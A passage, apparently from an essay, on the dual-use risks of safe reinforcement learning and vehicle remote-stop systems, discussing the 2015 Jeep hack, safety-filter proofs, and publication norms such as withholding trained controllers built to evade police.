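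Remote stopping has the same limit. Since 2009, General Motors has offered a service that slows a stolen car at the request of the police, but a thief who knows about it can try to find and disable the antenna. Making such a system compulsory would also create a new danger for everyone else, because an attacker may learn to send the stop command too. In 2015, two security researchers took control of a Jeep over its mobile connection while a journalist was driving it on a highway, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

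A remote command that cuts a car's power would also complicate safety proofs, because a filter guarantees safety only if the car carries out the actions the filter approves. Designers would have to show that the car stays safe if the power is cut at any moment, including in a tunnel, on a level crossing or in front of a lorry. It would be safer to send the command to the filter as a request, so that the filter could select how to stop, but the police would have to accept a delay of several seconds.

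Researchers can also decide what to publish. The NeurIPS checklist suggests safeguards such as controlled access and usage guidelines for models and data with a high risk of misuse. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* states that it releases no such models or data. That answer is reasonable for a shield tested on a frozen lake, a simulated highway and a taxiing aircraft.

Withholding general algorithms would be harmful because others could no longer check the safety claims. Daneshmand and colleagues published the settings they used for competing methods and the falls that occurred while their backup controllers were learning. Readers needed these details to see how much the improvement shrinks when those falls are counted. An engineer who relied on the uncorrected figure could damage a robot or injure someone.

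A narrower restriction would have much smaller drawbacks. A team that trains a controller to escape realistic police tactics with a particular commercial vehicle could publish the method and results but keep the trained network and vehicle model private. Few safe RL papers contain anything so specific. In other papers, authors could add one sentence to the impact statement saying what their method would do if its user listed capture as the unsafe state, and whether it would still work against a pursuer that reacts.
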